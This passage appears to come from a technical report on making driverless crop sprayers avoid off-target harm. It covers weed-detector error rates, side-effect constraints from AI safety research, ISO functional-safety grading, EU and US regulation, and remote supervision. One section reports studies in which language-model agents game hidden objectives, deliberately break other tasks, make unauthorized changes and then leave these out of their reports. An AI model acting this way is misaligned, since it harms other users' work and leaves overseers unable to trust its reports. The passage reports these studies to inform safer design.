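Setting the sensitivity lower reduces spraying, but the benefit may not last. Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025), in *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with a precision sprayer*, tested the system in Arkansas soybeans for three years. The lowest setting left 1,380 Palmer amaranth plants per hectare at harvest, compared with 343 at the highest setting and 268 with broadcast spraying. By the third year, plots on the lowest setting had 11,300 weeds per hectare at spraying time, up from 867 in the first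 year. The lower setting cut the area sprayed from 58 to 41 percent in the season's first treatment after the weeds emerged, but made no significant difference in the second treatment.

Soybean Research Info's *Targeted Spray Technology Tradeoffs and Patterns* leaves farmers and applicators to choose the setting that balances savings against missed weeds. That makes sense for the farmer's own costs, but the setting also affects how much herbicide can drift onto neighbors' land.

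The Avent trials don't show how often the machine sprayed crop plants by mistake. The crops tolerated the herbicides, so spraying them wasted chemical but did little damage. Better cameras would not prevent every such mistake. *A Review of Robotic Weeding Modalities for Site-Specific Weed Management* explains that some systems divide the image into cells the size of a nozzle's spray pattern. When the system detects a weed anywhere in a cell, the nozzle sprays the whole cell, including any crop plants in it.

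Another kind of sprayer identifies the crop and sprays everything else. Oliveira, Sales and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI-driven High-precision Spraying System*, tested this "all-but-the-crop" mode on transplanted onions in Georgia in January 2025, using an Ecorobotix ARA with 156 nozzles. The sprayer used 59 percent less chemical than broadcast spraying and left a similar number of weeds. The onions showed less injury after 14 days, though yields were not significantly different. The trial had only three replications. Both herbicides were ones that local onion growers already rely on, whereas a chemical that kills onions would kill every onion the sprayer failed to recognize.

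Bhourji and colleagues measured how often their spraying robot hit the wrong leaf. The robot holds a nozzle 12 centimeters from a diseased tomato leaf. In 12 trials in a commercial greenhouse in Abu Dhabi, it hit 92.4 percent of 312 detected leaves and also sprayed a neighboring leaf 6.1 percent of the time. Its aim was good, but the count leaves out diseased leaves the camera never detected, and a greenhouse has little wind to blow spray off target.

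Other tests are further from farm conditions. *Deep learning-based target spraying control of weeds in wheat fields* used artificial weeds and wheat on a conveyor belt moving at up to 0.6 meters per second, about a ninth of the sprayer's speed in the Arkansas trial. The detector found 97.7 percent of the weeds in its images. *Robotic System with AI for Real Time Weed Detection* (2025) reports 26 correct detections, three false alarms and one miss. With so few weeds, the true miss rate could be from about 0.1 to 19 percent.

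Detectors can also perform much worse on unfamiliar images. In *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026), a prototype weed detector for rice paddies achieved 5.6 percent precision on a different dataset, so about 17 of every 18 detections failed to match a weed even loosely. Its confidence scores in varied field conditions still ranged from 0.55 to 0.84, so an interlock cannot treat a detector's confidence as proof that a detection is correct.

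### Hard constraints

AI researchers have studied limits of this kind for a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, listed negative side effects as one of its problems and gave the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer. Researchers have since proposed three main ways to tell a machine to avoid such damage, and all three can be tried on a sprayer.

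A hard constraint rules out certain actions whatever their benefit. Every rule in the pseudocode is a hard constraint except the judgment clause. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) argues for applying the constraint first and letting the agent pursue its own objective using only the actions that remain. It contrasts this with work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, which puts the assigned task first and reduces side effects within an allowed loss of performance. A sprayer with a 5 percent allowance could detour around a hedge. But on a windy day the only safe choice may be to stop. In that case the sprayer would keep spraying, because stopping would lose all of the day's work and exceed the allowance.

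A hard constraint is easy to inspect and works well for the map boundary, but it limits a measurement that may not closely track the harm. The dicamba label allows spraying until two hours before sunset, but an inversion can start an hour before that cutoff. A sprayer working in a 4.5 mph wind two and a half hours before sunset could pass both the wind check and the clock check during an inversion that only the pair of thermometers would detect.

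The wind check can fail to prevent drift in two other ways. First, the drift cloud soon rises well above the boom, as in Wolf's trials, so an instrument at boom height measures a lower wind speed than the one at the top of the cloud. Second, closing a nozzle doesn't stop droplets already in the air. A 100-micron droplet released by a drone 10 feet up takes 10 seconds to fall, so a gust can carry it away even after the controller has correctly closed the nozzle.

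### Limits on the probability of harm

A limit on probability allows an action only if the estimated chance of harm is below some number. This is the closest match to "reasonable possibility", and it can combine evidence that separate checks consider one at a time. For example, it would allow spraying in a light wind blowing toward an empty field but block it if the same wind were blowing toward a picking crew.

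Someone still has to choose the number, and a small one can be misleading. A sprayer might be allowed to treat a row if the chance of drift reaching a person is below 1 in 10,000. An operator running eight such sprayers, each treating 100 rows a day, could then expose someone about every 12 days. A limit per season would reflect the total risk better than a limit per row, though it would be harder to program.

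The estimate also has to be right. Melki, Bombrun and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction*, show how to get a guarantee from a weed detector whose confidence scores are unreliable. A simple version works like this:

1. Take labeled images of weeds that the detector did not train on.
2. Score each as 1 minus the probability the detector gave to "weed". A high score means a weed the detector found unconvincing.
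3. Find the score that 90 percent of these weeds do not exceed. Say it is 0.8.
4. In the field, open the nozzle for any plant scoring 0.8 or less, meaning any plant with at least a 20 percent estimated probability of being a weed.

On average, the sprayer will then treat at least 90 percent of weeds, provided the field resembles the test images. The paddy detector shows how much a field can differ from those images.

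This guarantee limits how many weeds the sprayer misses, but not how many crop plants it hits. An engineer could instead calibrate the method on crop plants, so that the nozzle stays shut for at least 99.9 percent of them. That would take at least 999 calibration images. In the Georgia onion field, with 90,000 plants per acre, the sprayer could still hit 90 onions an acre. A grower might accept that error rate for onions, but nobody would accept it for people. A one-in-a-million limit would need about a million images of people in orchards.

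### Penalties for changing the surroundings

A penalty lets the machine weigh harm against the value of the task. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form:

score = outcome − β × harm rate

The harm rate compares the action with a reference action, and β sets how much harm counts. Suppose the reference action is waiting, and spraying one more row is worth $40 but adds a 1 percent chance of making a picker ill. If β is $3,000, the penalty is $30 and the machine sprays. If β is $5,000, the penalty is $50 and it waits. But if the crop's price doubles, the row is worth $80 and the machine sprays, even though the risk to the picker is the same.

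That formula needs a list of harms. Two older methods tried to do without one by penalizing change in general. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline such as doing nothing:

penalty = average over states of max(0, reachability from baseline − reachability now)

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, instead gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalizes any change in its ability to achieve them:

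penalty = average over goals of |value after acting − value after doing nothing|

Both methods are attractive because they might cover harms nobody listed in advance. If the sprayer killed the vines across the road, relative reachability would penalize it because a state with those vines alive could no longer be reached. But the same is true of the weeds, so the method would also penalize the sprayer for doing its job. And if a picker falls ill from the spray and recovers, the original state remained reachable, so the penalty may be close to zero.

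Attainable utility preservation has a different weakness. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* points out that the method protects only the agent's own options. If the spray makes a picker in the next orchard sick, the sprayer can still drive, refill and spray tomorrow, so the method doesn't penalize the harm unless one of its extra goals happens to depend on the picker.

The choice of baseline also causes problems. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that these methods typically compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) explains that the starting state is a poor substitute because it can penalize the agent for changes it did not cause, such as a sprayer for the neighbor's harvest. That paper compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so inaction is never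 penalized, even if a hose splits and the sprayer lets its tank drain onto the road.

A penalty is more useful for choosing among actions that the hard constraints already allow. Two routes through a field may both be legal, and a penalty on expected drift could favor the one that treats the downwind rows when the wind is lightest. A badly chosen β would waste some time or cause some avoidable drift, but the hard constraints would still prevent the machine from opening a nozzle beside a picking crew that the sensors had detected.

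### When the limit is only an instruction

Recent research on side effects mostly concerns AI agents built on language models, which follow written instructions and act through software tools. An engineer could give such an agent the pesticide label and tell it not to let spray drift. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this would be a mistake, although many of the models tested now have successors.

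In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a set of small grid-based test worlds from 2017 without explaining the goals or the safety rules. In Sokoban, the side-effects test, a hidden score drops when the agent pushes a box somewhere it cannot be retrieved. GPT-5-mini scored 41 out of about 45 on the visible measure and 35 on the hidden one. The gap is fairly small, but it shows that an agent can score well on its task while doing damage nobody told it to avoid.

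Stating a rule in an agent's instructions helps less than one might hope. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 268 conflicts in which an agent's task needed something another task was already using, such as disk space or a booked meeting room. In 44.5 percent of runs, the agent finished its own task and the other one failed. Adding a sentence that asked agents to avoid affecting existing work lowered that rate by only about 6 percentage points. Agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 65 percent of runs and deliberately interfered in more than two-thirds of those, so ignorance was not the main cause.

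AI agents that work on computer files can also cause damage outside their assigned area, much as spray can drift beyond the target field. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files, and 42 percent involved harm outside the project the agent was working on.

One response is to check the agent's actions from outside the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one guard that gives each action only the permissions it needs and another that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. A spray interlock follows the same principle. The planning software can send a request to open a nozzle, but a separate controller runs the checks and operates the valve.

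*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) goes further and lists what the agent may change, counting any other change as a violation. Eleven models attempted 201 office tasks, such as forwarding an email or moving a meeting, and made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of runs. When the request was ambiguous, the rate was 38.8 percent, even though the instructions told the models to ask rather than guess. The pseudocode's last line, "ask the applicator", would be unreliable if it depended on such a model to recognize when to ask.

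The test software could record every change the agent made and compare it with a list of permitted actions. A sprayer can likewise record every valve it opens and check it against a list, but it can't record where each droplet lands, so the buffer and weather checks are still necessary even when every nozzle opening is authorized.

The spray log should also come from the valve controller rather than from the agent's own report. Xie and colleagues audited ClashBench runs for disclosure, all of them runs in which the agent had deliberately displaced the other task. In 31.9 percent of these, the agent's final message reported success and mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done. A spray log with similar omissions would be of little use to an inspector investigating drift.

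## Designing and certifying the machine to fail safely

An interlock protects people only while it works. A brake can seize, a valve can stick open, and the cable to a lidar can wear through. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly or failing safely. Engineers give each safety-related control function a performance level, a grade of how reliable it must be given the risk it controls.

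Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) matter most for driverless farm machines. ISO 25119 covers how to choose a performance level and build to it. Its second part, ISO's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* (2023), contains the grading method. ISO 18497 covers automated functions, such as detecting obstacles and staying inside the field. European law gives manufacturers a strong reason to follow standards like these, though neither is itself a law.

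### How a control function gets its grade

The work goes roughly like this:

1. Describe the function, its limits and everything it connects to.
2. List the ways it could fail in each operating situation, including foreseeable misuse. ISO's examples include a vehicle that doesn't stop properly, drives while in neutral or steers the wrong way.
3. Rate each failure for severity, exposure and controllability, and read the required performance level off a grid.
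4. Design the hardware and software to that level.
5. Verify that the result matches the specification, then validate that a machine built to that specification is safe in real use.

Severity is how badly the failure could hurt someone. Exposure is how often people are in a position to be hurt by it. Controllability is how likely the operator or a bystander is to avoid the harm once the failure has happened. In simplified form, the classes are:

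| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First aid at most | Almost never | Easy to avoid |
| 1 | Needs medical care, full recovery | Less than once a year | More than 99% of people avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe, survival probable | More than once a year | More than 90% avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening, survival uncertain | More than once a month | Most people cannot avoid harm |
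| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every time the machine works | (no such class) |

The grid works roughly like adding the three class numbers. A total of 6 gives level a, the lowest, and each extra point raises the level by one, up to level e at 10. A lower total, or a severity of 0, requires only "quality measures", meaning ordinary good engineering with no special reliability target.

ISO 13849, the general standard for machine control systems, sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures for each of its own levels, a to e. Level a allows up to one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours of operation, and level d up to one in a million. Suppose 250 sprayers, about the number of GUSS machines in use, each work 1,000 hours a year. At the maximum rates, the fleet would have 25 dangerous failures a year under level a and one every four years under level d.

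Under ISO 25119, a system's level depends on how durable its parts are, how they are laid out, what share of dangerous faults the system detects by itself, how likely one event is to disable two parts at once, and how carefully the engineers developed the software. A basic layout has one channel, so a single fault can disable the function. A better layout has two channels, either of which can stop the machine, though the second adds little if both run off the same fuse.

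The standard doesn't assign performance levels to particular applications. A more specific standard for one kind of machine can do that, but where none exists, the manufacturer chooses the level, even though it also pays for the extra reliability that a higher level requires.

### A worker in the row and a nozzle past the boundary

Consider a driverless airblast sprayer moving at 3 mph. In the first case, a fault in its braking system stops it from braking for a worker in the row. In the second, a valve sticks and a nozzle keeps spraying after the machine has crossed the boundary of the treatment area. The second case has a different rating depending on what lies beyond. These ratings are illustrative, and another engineer could defend different ones:

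| | Fails to stop for a worker | Open nozzle, pickers beyond the boundary | Open nozzle, vineyard beyond the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3: the machine could crush the worker | 1: illness, with recovery | 0: nobody is hurt |
| Exposure | 3: workers enter the row every month | 2: pickers are there a few times a year | Makes no difference |
| Controllability | 3: the worker may be facing away and wearing ear protection | 3: the pickers may not notice until the spray reaches them | Makes no difference |
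| Total | 9 | 6 | None needed |
| Required level | d | a | Quality measures only |

Small changes in these assumptions can change the required level. If the engineer argues that nearly everyone would hear a diesel sprayer coming and step aside, controllability in the first case falls to 1 and the required level falls from d to b, which allows ten times as many dangerous failures on the ISO 13849 scale. If the tank contains an insecticide that could kill a picker, severity in the second case rises to 3 and the required level rises from a to c. But the engineer has to choose the rating before anyone knows which chemicals a customer will spray or who will be working next to the field.

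Removing the driver also changes the ratings. It lowers the exposure for accidents such as rollovers, because no driver is on the machine to be hurt. But a driver who feels the brakes fail can steer away or cut the engine, and one who sees a nozzle still running can shut off the pump. Without a driver, controllability depends on bystanders and on a supervisor who may be watching a different machine. A function that needed only a modest grade on an ordinary sprayer can therefore need a higher one on a driverless model.

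Other standards can give stricter answers. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft, 2016) used the standard for personal care robots to assess a field robot, because its description of outdoor, autonomous person carriers fit reasonably well. That standard requires level e for avoiding hazardous collisions and for keeping the robot out of forbidden areas, and level d for the emergency stop. According to the standard, level e might not be achievable for sensors, in which case the designer must reduce the risk from sensor failures as far as is reasonably practicable.

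The orchard robot in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* weighs 1.9 tonnes fully loaded and can travel at 3 meters per second. No established standard applied specifically to it during the project, so its designers used ISO 13849. They had reviewed the safety systems on autonomous industrial vehicles and found them inadequate for the variability of an orchard.

A vehicle that may hit somebody should usually stop. If a nozzle is stuck open, the controller has to shut off the pump or a main valve first, because stopping the vehicle would put the whole flow on one patch of ground. A flow meter can detect this fault by measuring flow when every nozzle should be closed. If the meter detects it and the main valve closes within one second, a sprayer moving at 3 mph will travel at most about 4.4 feet before the flow stops. Nozzle valves can also have springs that close them when power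 fails, so a broken wire stops the spray.

These are ordinary safeguards. *Deterministic Edge-Controlled Precision Fertigation System with Spatial Task Scheduling and Hardware–Software* describes a system whose fertilizer pump can run only while the water pump is running. The system also limits run times, checks that its sensors are still sending data, and has a watchdog, a circuit or program that intervenes when the controller stops responding. The designers referred to ISO 18497, but part of their aim was to protect the crop's roots from undiluted fertilizer. A sprayer manufacturer could protect the neighbor's vines in the same way, but the grading method does not require it.

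### Why the vineyard scores zero

Severity ratings cover only injury to people, so a nozzle that kills a neighbor's whole vineyard, or every fish in a stream, scores zero, the same as one that drips on bare gravel. Functional safety standards such as ISO 25119 "only address human dangers", as Ingibergsson and colleagues put it. ISO 12100, the general machine safety standard, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health. A draft ISO standard for earth-moving machines also uses examples of injuries to classify harm.

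ISO 25119 covers hazards from toxicity only when a malfunction of the control system directly causes them. The standard applies if a stuck valve sprays a picker, but not if the picker breathes drift from a sprayer whose valves are all working properly, which is how most drift occurs.

One argument for keeping the scale this narrow is that high reliability is expensive. If the scale also covered property and environmental damage, its designers would have to decide how many damaged vines equal a broken leg. Engineers might then protect crops with money that would have prevented more injuries elsewhere. But Ingibergsson and colleagues point out that European law on damages recognizes economic loss as well as physical injury, and they conclude that safety work should cover the robot's whole operation. A separate scale for environmental and property damage would avoid weighing that damage against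 injuries. It could require, say, a second shutoff valve on any sprayer that works beside water, without changing the grades for injuries.

ISO's examples focus on driving failures. The annex to an older European version of the standard, SIST's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* (2014), works through the transmission of a forage harvester that stops unintentionally or doesn't move when commanded. A manufacturer who wants to grade a boundary shutoff has to work out how to apply these examples without guidance.

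ISO 25119 excludes agricultural aircraft, so its method does not cover spray drones. A drone also cannot rely on a ground vehicle's simplest safe state, with the motors switched off, because in midair it would fall.

### What ISO 18497 covers

The 2018 edition of ISO 18497 was a single document about "highly automated agricultural machines". *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation* (Kernazitskas, 2022), by a safety engineer for California's workplace standards board, lists its main principles. The machine needs a perception system that can detect and locate people and other obstacles, and one that keeps it inside the working area. It must check that the hazard zone is clear before each movement. If an obstacle appears in the zone during automated work, the machine must give an alarm and enter a safe state that its designer has defined. A local or remote operator must be able to start,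 stop and adequately supervise it.

In July 2024 ISO replaced that document with four parts:

| Part | Subject | Relevance to a driverless sprayer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design principles and vocabulary | Starting up, switching modes, alarms, monitoring, faults |
| 2 | Obstacle protection | Detecting a worker in the row before contact |
| 3 | Autonomous operating zones | Keeping the vehicle from leaving the mapped area |
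| 4 | Verification and validation | Showing that the other parts' principles have been put into practice |

Part 1 of ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) describes each combination of functions and modes instead of assigning the whole machine one of the six levels of automation used for cars. A single level would mislead because a tractor can steer itself while a person controls the height of the implement behind it. A machine is "partially automated" if some functions run automatically but a person stays in control throughout. It is "semi-autonomous" if some functions work without an operator for part of the job, and "autonomous" if they do so for all of it. Setting up the machine beforehand doesn't count as operating it.

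That approach suits sprayers, in which one company may supply the steering and another the nozzles. Someone must still be required to assess how the two systems interact. If the steering system stops the vehicle for a pedestrian but the spraying system receives no signal explaining why, the nozzles can spray the pedestrian even though both systems are working as their suppliers intended.

Part 3 applies to the vehicle and not to its spray, like the virtual fence on GUSS's orchard map, so it does not address the open nozzle. According to ISO, the published version covers systems that "prevent unintended excursions beyond the boundary" by the vehicle. A 2022 draft, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2023), treats the operating zone as a way to reduce contact with obstacles. It does not cover where to place the zone or whether to use physical or virtual boundaries.

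The series also doesn't apply to forestry, public roads or machines made before the standard came out. The road exclusion matters on farms with scattered blocks, where a sprayer may have to cross a public lane between them. The parts set general principles that ISO expects more specific standards to build on. Until a specific standard exists for driverless sprayers, the manufacturer sets the numbers from its own risk assessment.

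### When nothing has broken

The software can mistake a crouching picker for a stump even when the lidar and every other part are working properly. Performance levels deal poorly with this kind of error because they were developed around component failures.

ISO 25119 covers hazards from the "malfunctioning behaviour" of electronic control systems, but the quantities in its grading method, such as the average time to a dangerous failure, don't measure how often a detector misses people. A camera that never breaks can still consistently fail to detect people in green jackets. A lawyer could argue that a detector that misses a person is faulted, because the standard describes a faulted unit as one that doesn't perform its safety function as intended.

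Suppose a sprayer meets one person an hour and its detector misses one in 1,000. It would miss someone about once every 1,000 hours, a thousand times the worst rate for dangerous failures at level d. Most misses wouldn't end in a collision, because people move and the detector usually gets another chance. But if missed detections caused most of the risk, duplicating the electronics to move from level c to level d would do little to protect a person in the row. Encounters with people are not rare. Kernazitskas reports that Monarch, which makes a driver-optional electric tractor, gave California officials data showing that its tractors detected workers thousands of times a month.

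Ingibergsson and colleagues interpreted the performance level as applying to whether the camera and its software are functioning, and proposed that a different standard govern how well the software recognizes obstacles. They then tested two simple checks on a commercial stereo camera from the machinery maker Claas. The first required the image to contain a reasonable spread of brightness, which a covered lens would not produce. For the second, they put a white square with a black cross where the camera should always see it and required the software to find more than 900 points in the right place.

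The checks detected completely covered lenses but missed partly covered ones, so the system kept relying on images that showed only part of the scene. Mud on half a lens should be expected on a sprayer. It also doesn't fit neatly into either of the two categories, because the camera has a fault but the result is that the software fails to detect a person.

Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448 ("safety of the intended functionality"), for hazards that arise because a system's design or sensors are inadequate for a situation, even though everything works. The designer looks for situations that trigger errors, changes the system or restricts where it may be used, and then tests for triggers that nobody had thought of. For an orchard sprayer, triggers might include low sun along the row, dust, its own spray mist or a child half hidden by a bin.

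The standards therefore ask for different things:

| | A component fails | The system misjudges the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The valve sticks open | The detector takes a picker for a stump |
| Main standards | ISO 25119, ISO 13849 | ISO 12100 and ISO 18497 for farm machines; ISO 21448 for cars |
| What the designer estimates | How often a dangerous failure occurs and whether the system notices it | How often the system errs, and in which conditions |
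| Typical remedy | A second channel, self-tests, closing on loss of power | A different kind of sensor, a lower speed, tighter limits on where and when it works |
| Evidence | Component data, fault injection, design reviews | Trials in representative and deliberately difficult conditions |

Part 1 of ISO 18497 reflects this difference in a note to its definitions. The note distinguishes a safety function, whose failure can immediately raise the risk, from a hazardous function, which can cause harm "in normal operation without failure". Its example of a hazardous function is driving, and spraying surely qualifies too. A hazardous function needs a risk analysis under ISO 12100 even if no component ever fails, so a manufacturer can't claim that nobody has to address misjudgment. But this general duty to analyze risk doesn't set a limit on how many pickers a machine may fail to detect.

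*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) proposes a framework for describing the conditions in which an autonomous farm machine is designed to work. Carmakers already use such descriptions. A sprayer's might include crop height, slope, light and whether people may be nearby. With a precise description, the validation team would know which conditions to test, and the operator would know when not to run the machine. *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (2025) describes a working group at VDMA, the German machinery manufacturers' association, which is writing guidelines for testing whether sensors detect people in such conditions.

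This difficulty is worse in forestry, because hills and tree trunks block the view. *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines* (2024) suggests adding a drone that looks for people from above, and argues for a risk assessment that combines the machinery standards with ISO 21448 and cybersecurity standards. This combination makes sense for sprayers too, because a tampered map could send one into the wrong orchard even when all its components are working.

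### European law from January 2027

EU Regulation 2023/1230 is due to replace the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. Manufacturers don't have to follow any particular standard to meet the regulation's essential health and safety requirements. But a machine that complies with a standard the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. A manufacturer that doesn't use a listed standard has to prove that its machine meets the requirements without the help of that presumption.

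The old directive had no provisions specifically for driverless machines. *European stakeholders’ perspectives on implementation potential of precision weed control*, a study of laser-weeding robots, describes the applicable law as a mix of general rules on product safety, workplaces, liability and data. The new regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it carries out all its essential safety functions without permanent interaction from an operator. It must either work in an enclosed zone with protection around the perimeter, or have devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. An orchard sprayer will usually need the devices, since few growers could fence off every block.

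Where relevant, such a machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information and give limited commands. The function must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention. It may let the supervisor stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor may restart or move the machine only when they can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive. So if the connection is lost, the sprayer has to stop, and the designer has to make sure that the spray shuts off too.

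One requirement comes very close to a side-effect constraint. Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying degrees of autonomy must not cause a machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. Spraying over the boundary seems to violate this, whoever or whatever is on the other side. The requirement clearly covers a system that keeps learning in the field, but most detectors are trained at the factory and then stay fixed until the next update, and the wording is ambiguous about whether those count.

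The same phrase affects who checks the machine. For most machinery, the manufacturer does its own assessment, keeps a technical file and applies the CE mark, but an independent body must assess systems that use machine learning and self-evolving behavior to perform safety functions. A driverless sprayer with a conventional obstacle sensor can therefore reach the market on the manufacturer's own declaration, while a similar one with a learning detector may need outside approval.

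Pesticide equipment has its own section, which the regulation carries over from the old directive. The manufacturer must assess the risk of unintended exposure of the environment and design the machine to prevent it. The sprayer must put pesticide on target areas, minimize losses elsewhere and prevent drift to the environment. It must not leak when spraying stops, and the manufacturer must test the relevant parts. An operator must also be able to stop the application immediately from the operating position. This requirement is harder to interpret for a driverless sprayer, where the operating position is presumably the supervisor's screen and the shutoff may depend on a radio link instead of a switch beside the steering wheel.

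This section protects the environment directly, which makes up for some of what ISO 25119 leaves out, but it doesn't solve the grading problem. The European edition of ISO 25119 contains a table matching its clauses to the old directive's requirements. The table lists the reliability of control systems as covered, but marks every requirement for pesticide equipment, including the one on drift, "NOT COVERED". A manufacturer that complies fully with the standard therefore gains no presumption of conformity on drift and will need other evidence, such as compliance with the separate ISO 16119 standards on the environmental performance of sprayers. Those standards deal mainly with pumps, tanks, nozzles and booms, and the manufacturer has to decide for itself how dependable the software that closes the nozzles should be.

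ISO opened a ballot on another committee draft of the ISO 25119 grading method on October 28, 2026, less than three months before the regulation applies, so the revised version can't realistically be finished by then. Its scope still excludes aircraft and doesn't set performance levels for particular applications.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act also treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that needs independent assessment under its own safety law. The developer then has duties on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A detector that stops the sprayer for people could be high-risk, but only if machinery law requires an outside assessor to check it. The Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers property, which might in principle cover a detector whose failure could kill a neighbor's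 crop.

These duties were due to apply to products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers had complained about having to satisfy two overlapping laws, and in 2026 the EU institutions negotiated over whether machinery law alone should cover AI in machines. Anyone designing a sprayer for sale in 2027 should work from the amended Act rather than the 2024 version.

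### The United States and the missing benchmarks

An American manufacturer needs no federal approval to sell a driverless sprayer and doesn't have to apply either ISO standard. Kernazitskas found that federal farm safety rules cover moving parts and training but don't specifically address autonomous equipment. Companies follow the standards because customers or insurers require it, because they need to for European sales, or because a court may later ask why they didn't. Unless a case reaches court, they don't have to show anyone their risk assessments.

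Manufacturers have reasonable grounds for preferring standards to detailed regulation. Farm machines vary widely, and a stopping distance that makes sense for a 1.9-tonne orchard robot would be useless for a large tractor pulling a wide boom. ISO gives this variety as its reason for setting general principles first. Standards are also quicker to revise than law, at least in theory, and a company that meets one set can sell the same machine in many countries. Delay also leaves workers exposed to dangers that driverless machines could reduce. Monarch told the California board that tractor accidents account for about a third of farm deaths each year, and that driverless spraying keeps workers away from the chemicals. The board's staff agreed that removing the worker is the most effective protection for jobs such as spraying.

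Monarch wanted California to change its rule requiring an operator at the controls, provided that the manufacturer certified its technology and the machine met several conditions. Two of these conditions, on detecting people and staying within the working area, almost repeat the wording of the 2018 ISO standard. Others are numerical, such as requiring the tractor to stop before anyone comes within seven feet and to complete 500 hours with an operator on board before it works without one. The standard specifies no such distance or number of hours. According to the petition, the conditions came from a temporary permission that the state had already given the company.

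Kernazitskas makes this criticism directly, noting that the 2018 standard offers general principles but no "prescriptive requirements or specific benchmarks". On a literal reading, a system that detects most people satisfies a requirement to be "capable of detecting" them. The staff suggested that an advisory committee discuss benchmarks for detection, backup systems for emergency stops, testing and maintenance of sensors, and ways of keeping the machine in its field. Spray drift is not on the list, which is understandable for a workplace agency but means that another body would have to address the open nozzle.

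The 2024 edition only partly addresses the criticism. According to ISO's published contents list, the final draft of Part 2 has an annex on obstacle detection performance and another on the design of warning and hazard zones. Both are marked "informative", so a manufacturer can comply with the standard without following them. The detailed requirements still depend on the machine and its use.

A benchmark can also be too specific. An early draft of the 2018 standard defined a barrel-shaped obstacle that machines had to detect. In *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines in Agriculture* (2016), Steen and colleagues trained an image detector that recognized the barrel with few false alarms but did not detect people in the same pictures. A machine relying on such a detector might have passed the test and still driven into a worker.

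A better test would use people or realistic dummies in many positions, with dust, glare, wet leaves and partly hidden bodies. It would report the share detected at each distance, with enough trials to make a low miss rate credible. Such tests are still immature. *REDA*, a paper on validating sensors that detect people, cites a review of automated driving research that found a lack of methods for proving that perception systems are reliable. If carmakers, with far larger budgets and smoother ground, haven't settled how to do this, a sprayer company that declares its machine detects people should be asked for its test data.

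## Deciding how much human supervision to require

A manufacturer that can't prove its detector finds nearly everyone can still put a person in charge of the machine. That person might be a driver aboard, an observer in the field or a remote supervisor watching several machines. The remaining choice is to have nobody watch. Each person is placed to prevent different harms:

| Danger | Driver aboard | Observer in the field | Remote supervisor of several machines |
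|---|---|---|---|
| A worker steps into the row | Can brake, if looking ahead | Can stop the machine, if the worker is in view | Mostly relies on the machine's own alert |
| A crew is picking in the next orchard | Often can't see through the trees | Can watch the boundary | Can phone the neighbor beforehand |
| The wind turns or an inversion forms | Can notice dust hanging in the air | Can notice it too | Can read a weather station |
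| A nozzle sticks open | Can see it and shut off the pump | Can see it from behind | Knows only if a flow meter reports it |
| The machine rolls over | May be crushed | Is safe at a distance | Is safe |
| Spray reaches the operator | Is the person most exposed | Is exposed if standing downwind | Is not exposed |

When nobody is supervising the machine, preventing off-target harm depends on its sensors, map and interlocks. Human supervisors can't do much about vapor that leaves the field two days after spraying.

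A driver is the most expensive of the three and is not always the most useful. In the Tulare County case, an observer at the orchard boundary would have been much more likely than the applicator to see the harvest crews. Kevin Bland, who represents construction contractors, told California regulators that his last three fatality cases involved people struck by equipment that had a driver. Because nearly all equipment has a driver, these cases reveal little about the relative risk, but they do show that having a driver does not always prevent deaths.

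Remote supervision is likely to work less well in an orchard than in theory. If a supervisor watches eight sprayers in turn for ten seconds each, each sprayer goes unwatched for 70 seconds at a time. At 3 mph, it travels about 310 feet in those 70 seconds. A person walking toward a stationary sprayer at the same speed would cross the 100-foot exclusion zone in 23 seconds.

In practice, then, the supervisor waits for alerts. The machine can send one when it detects a problem, such as a lost satellite signal or an object it can't classify. But if it misclassifies a crouching picker as a stump, the supervisor gets no alert. Several alerts can also arrive at once, or one can arrive while the supervisor is away. According to Agri-Pulse, concerns raised at one California hearing included eight tractors stopping at once for unknown reasons and an operator needing a bathroom break.

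### California's operator rule

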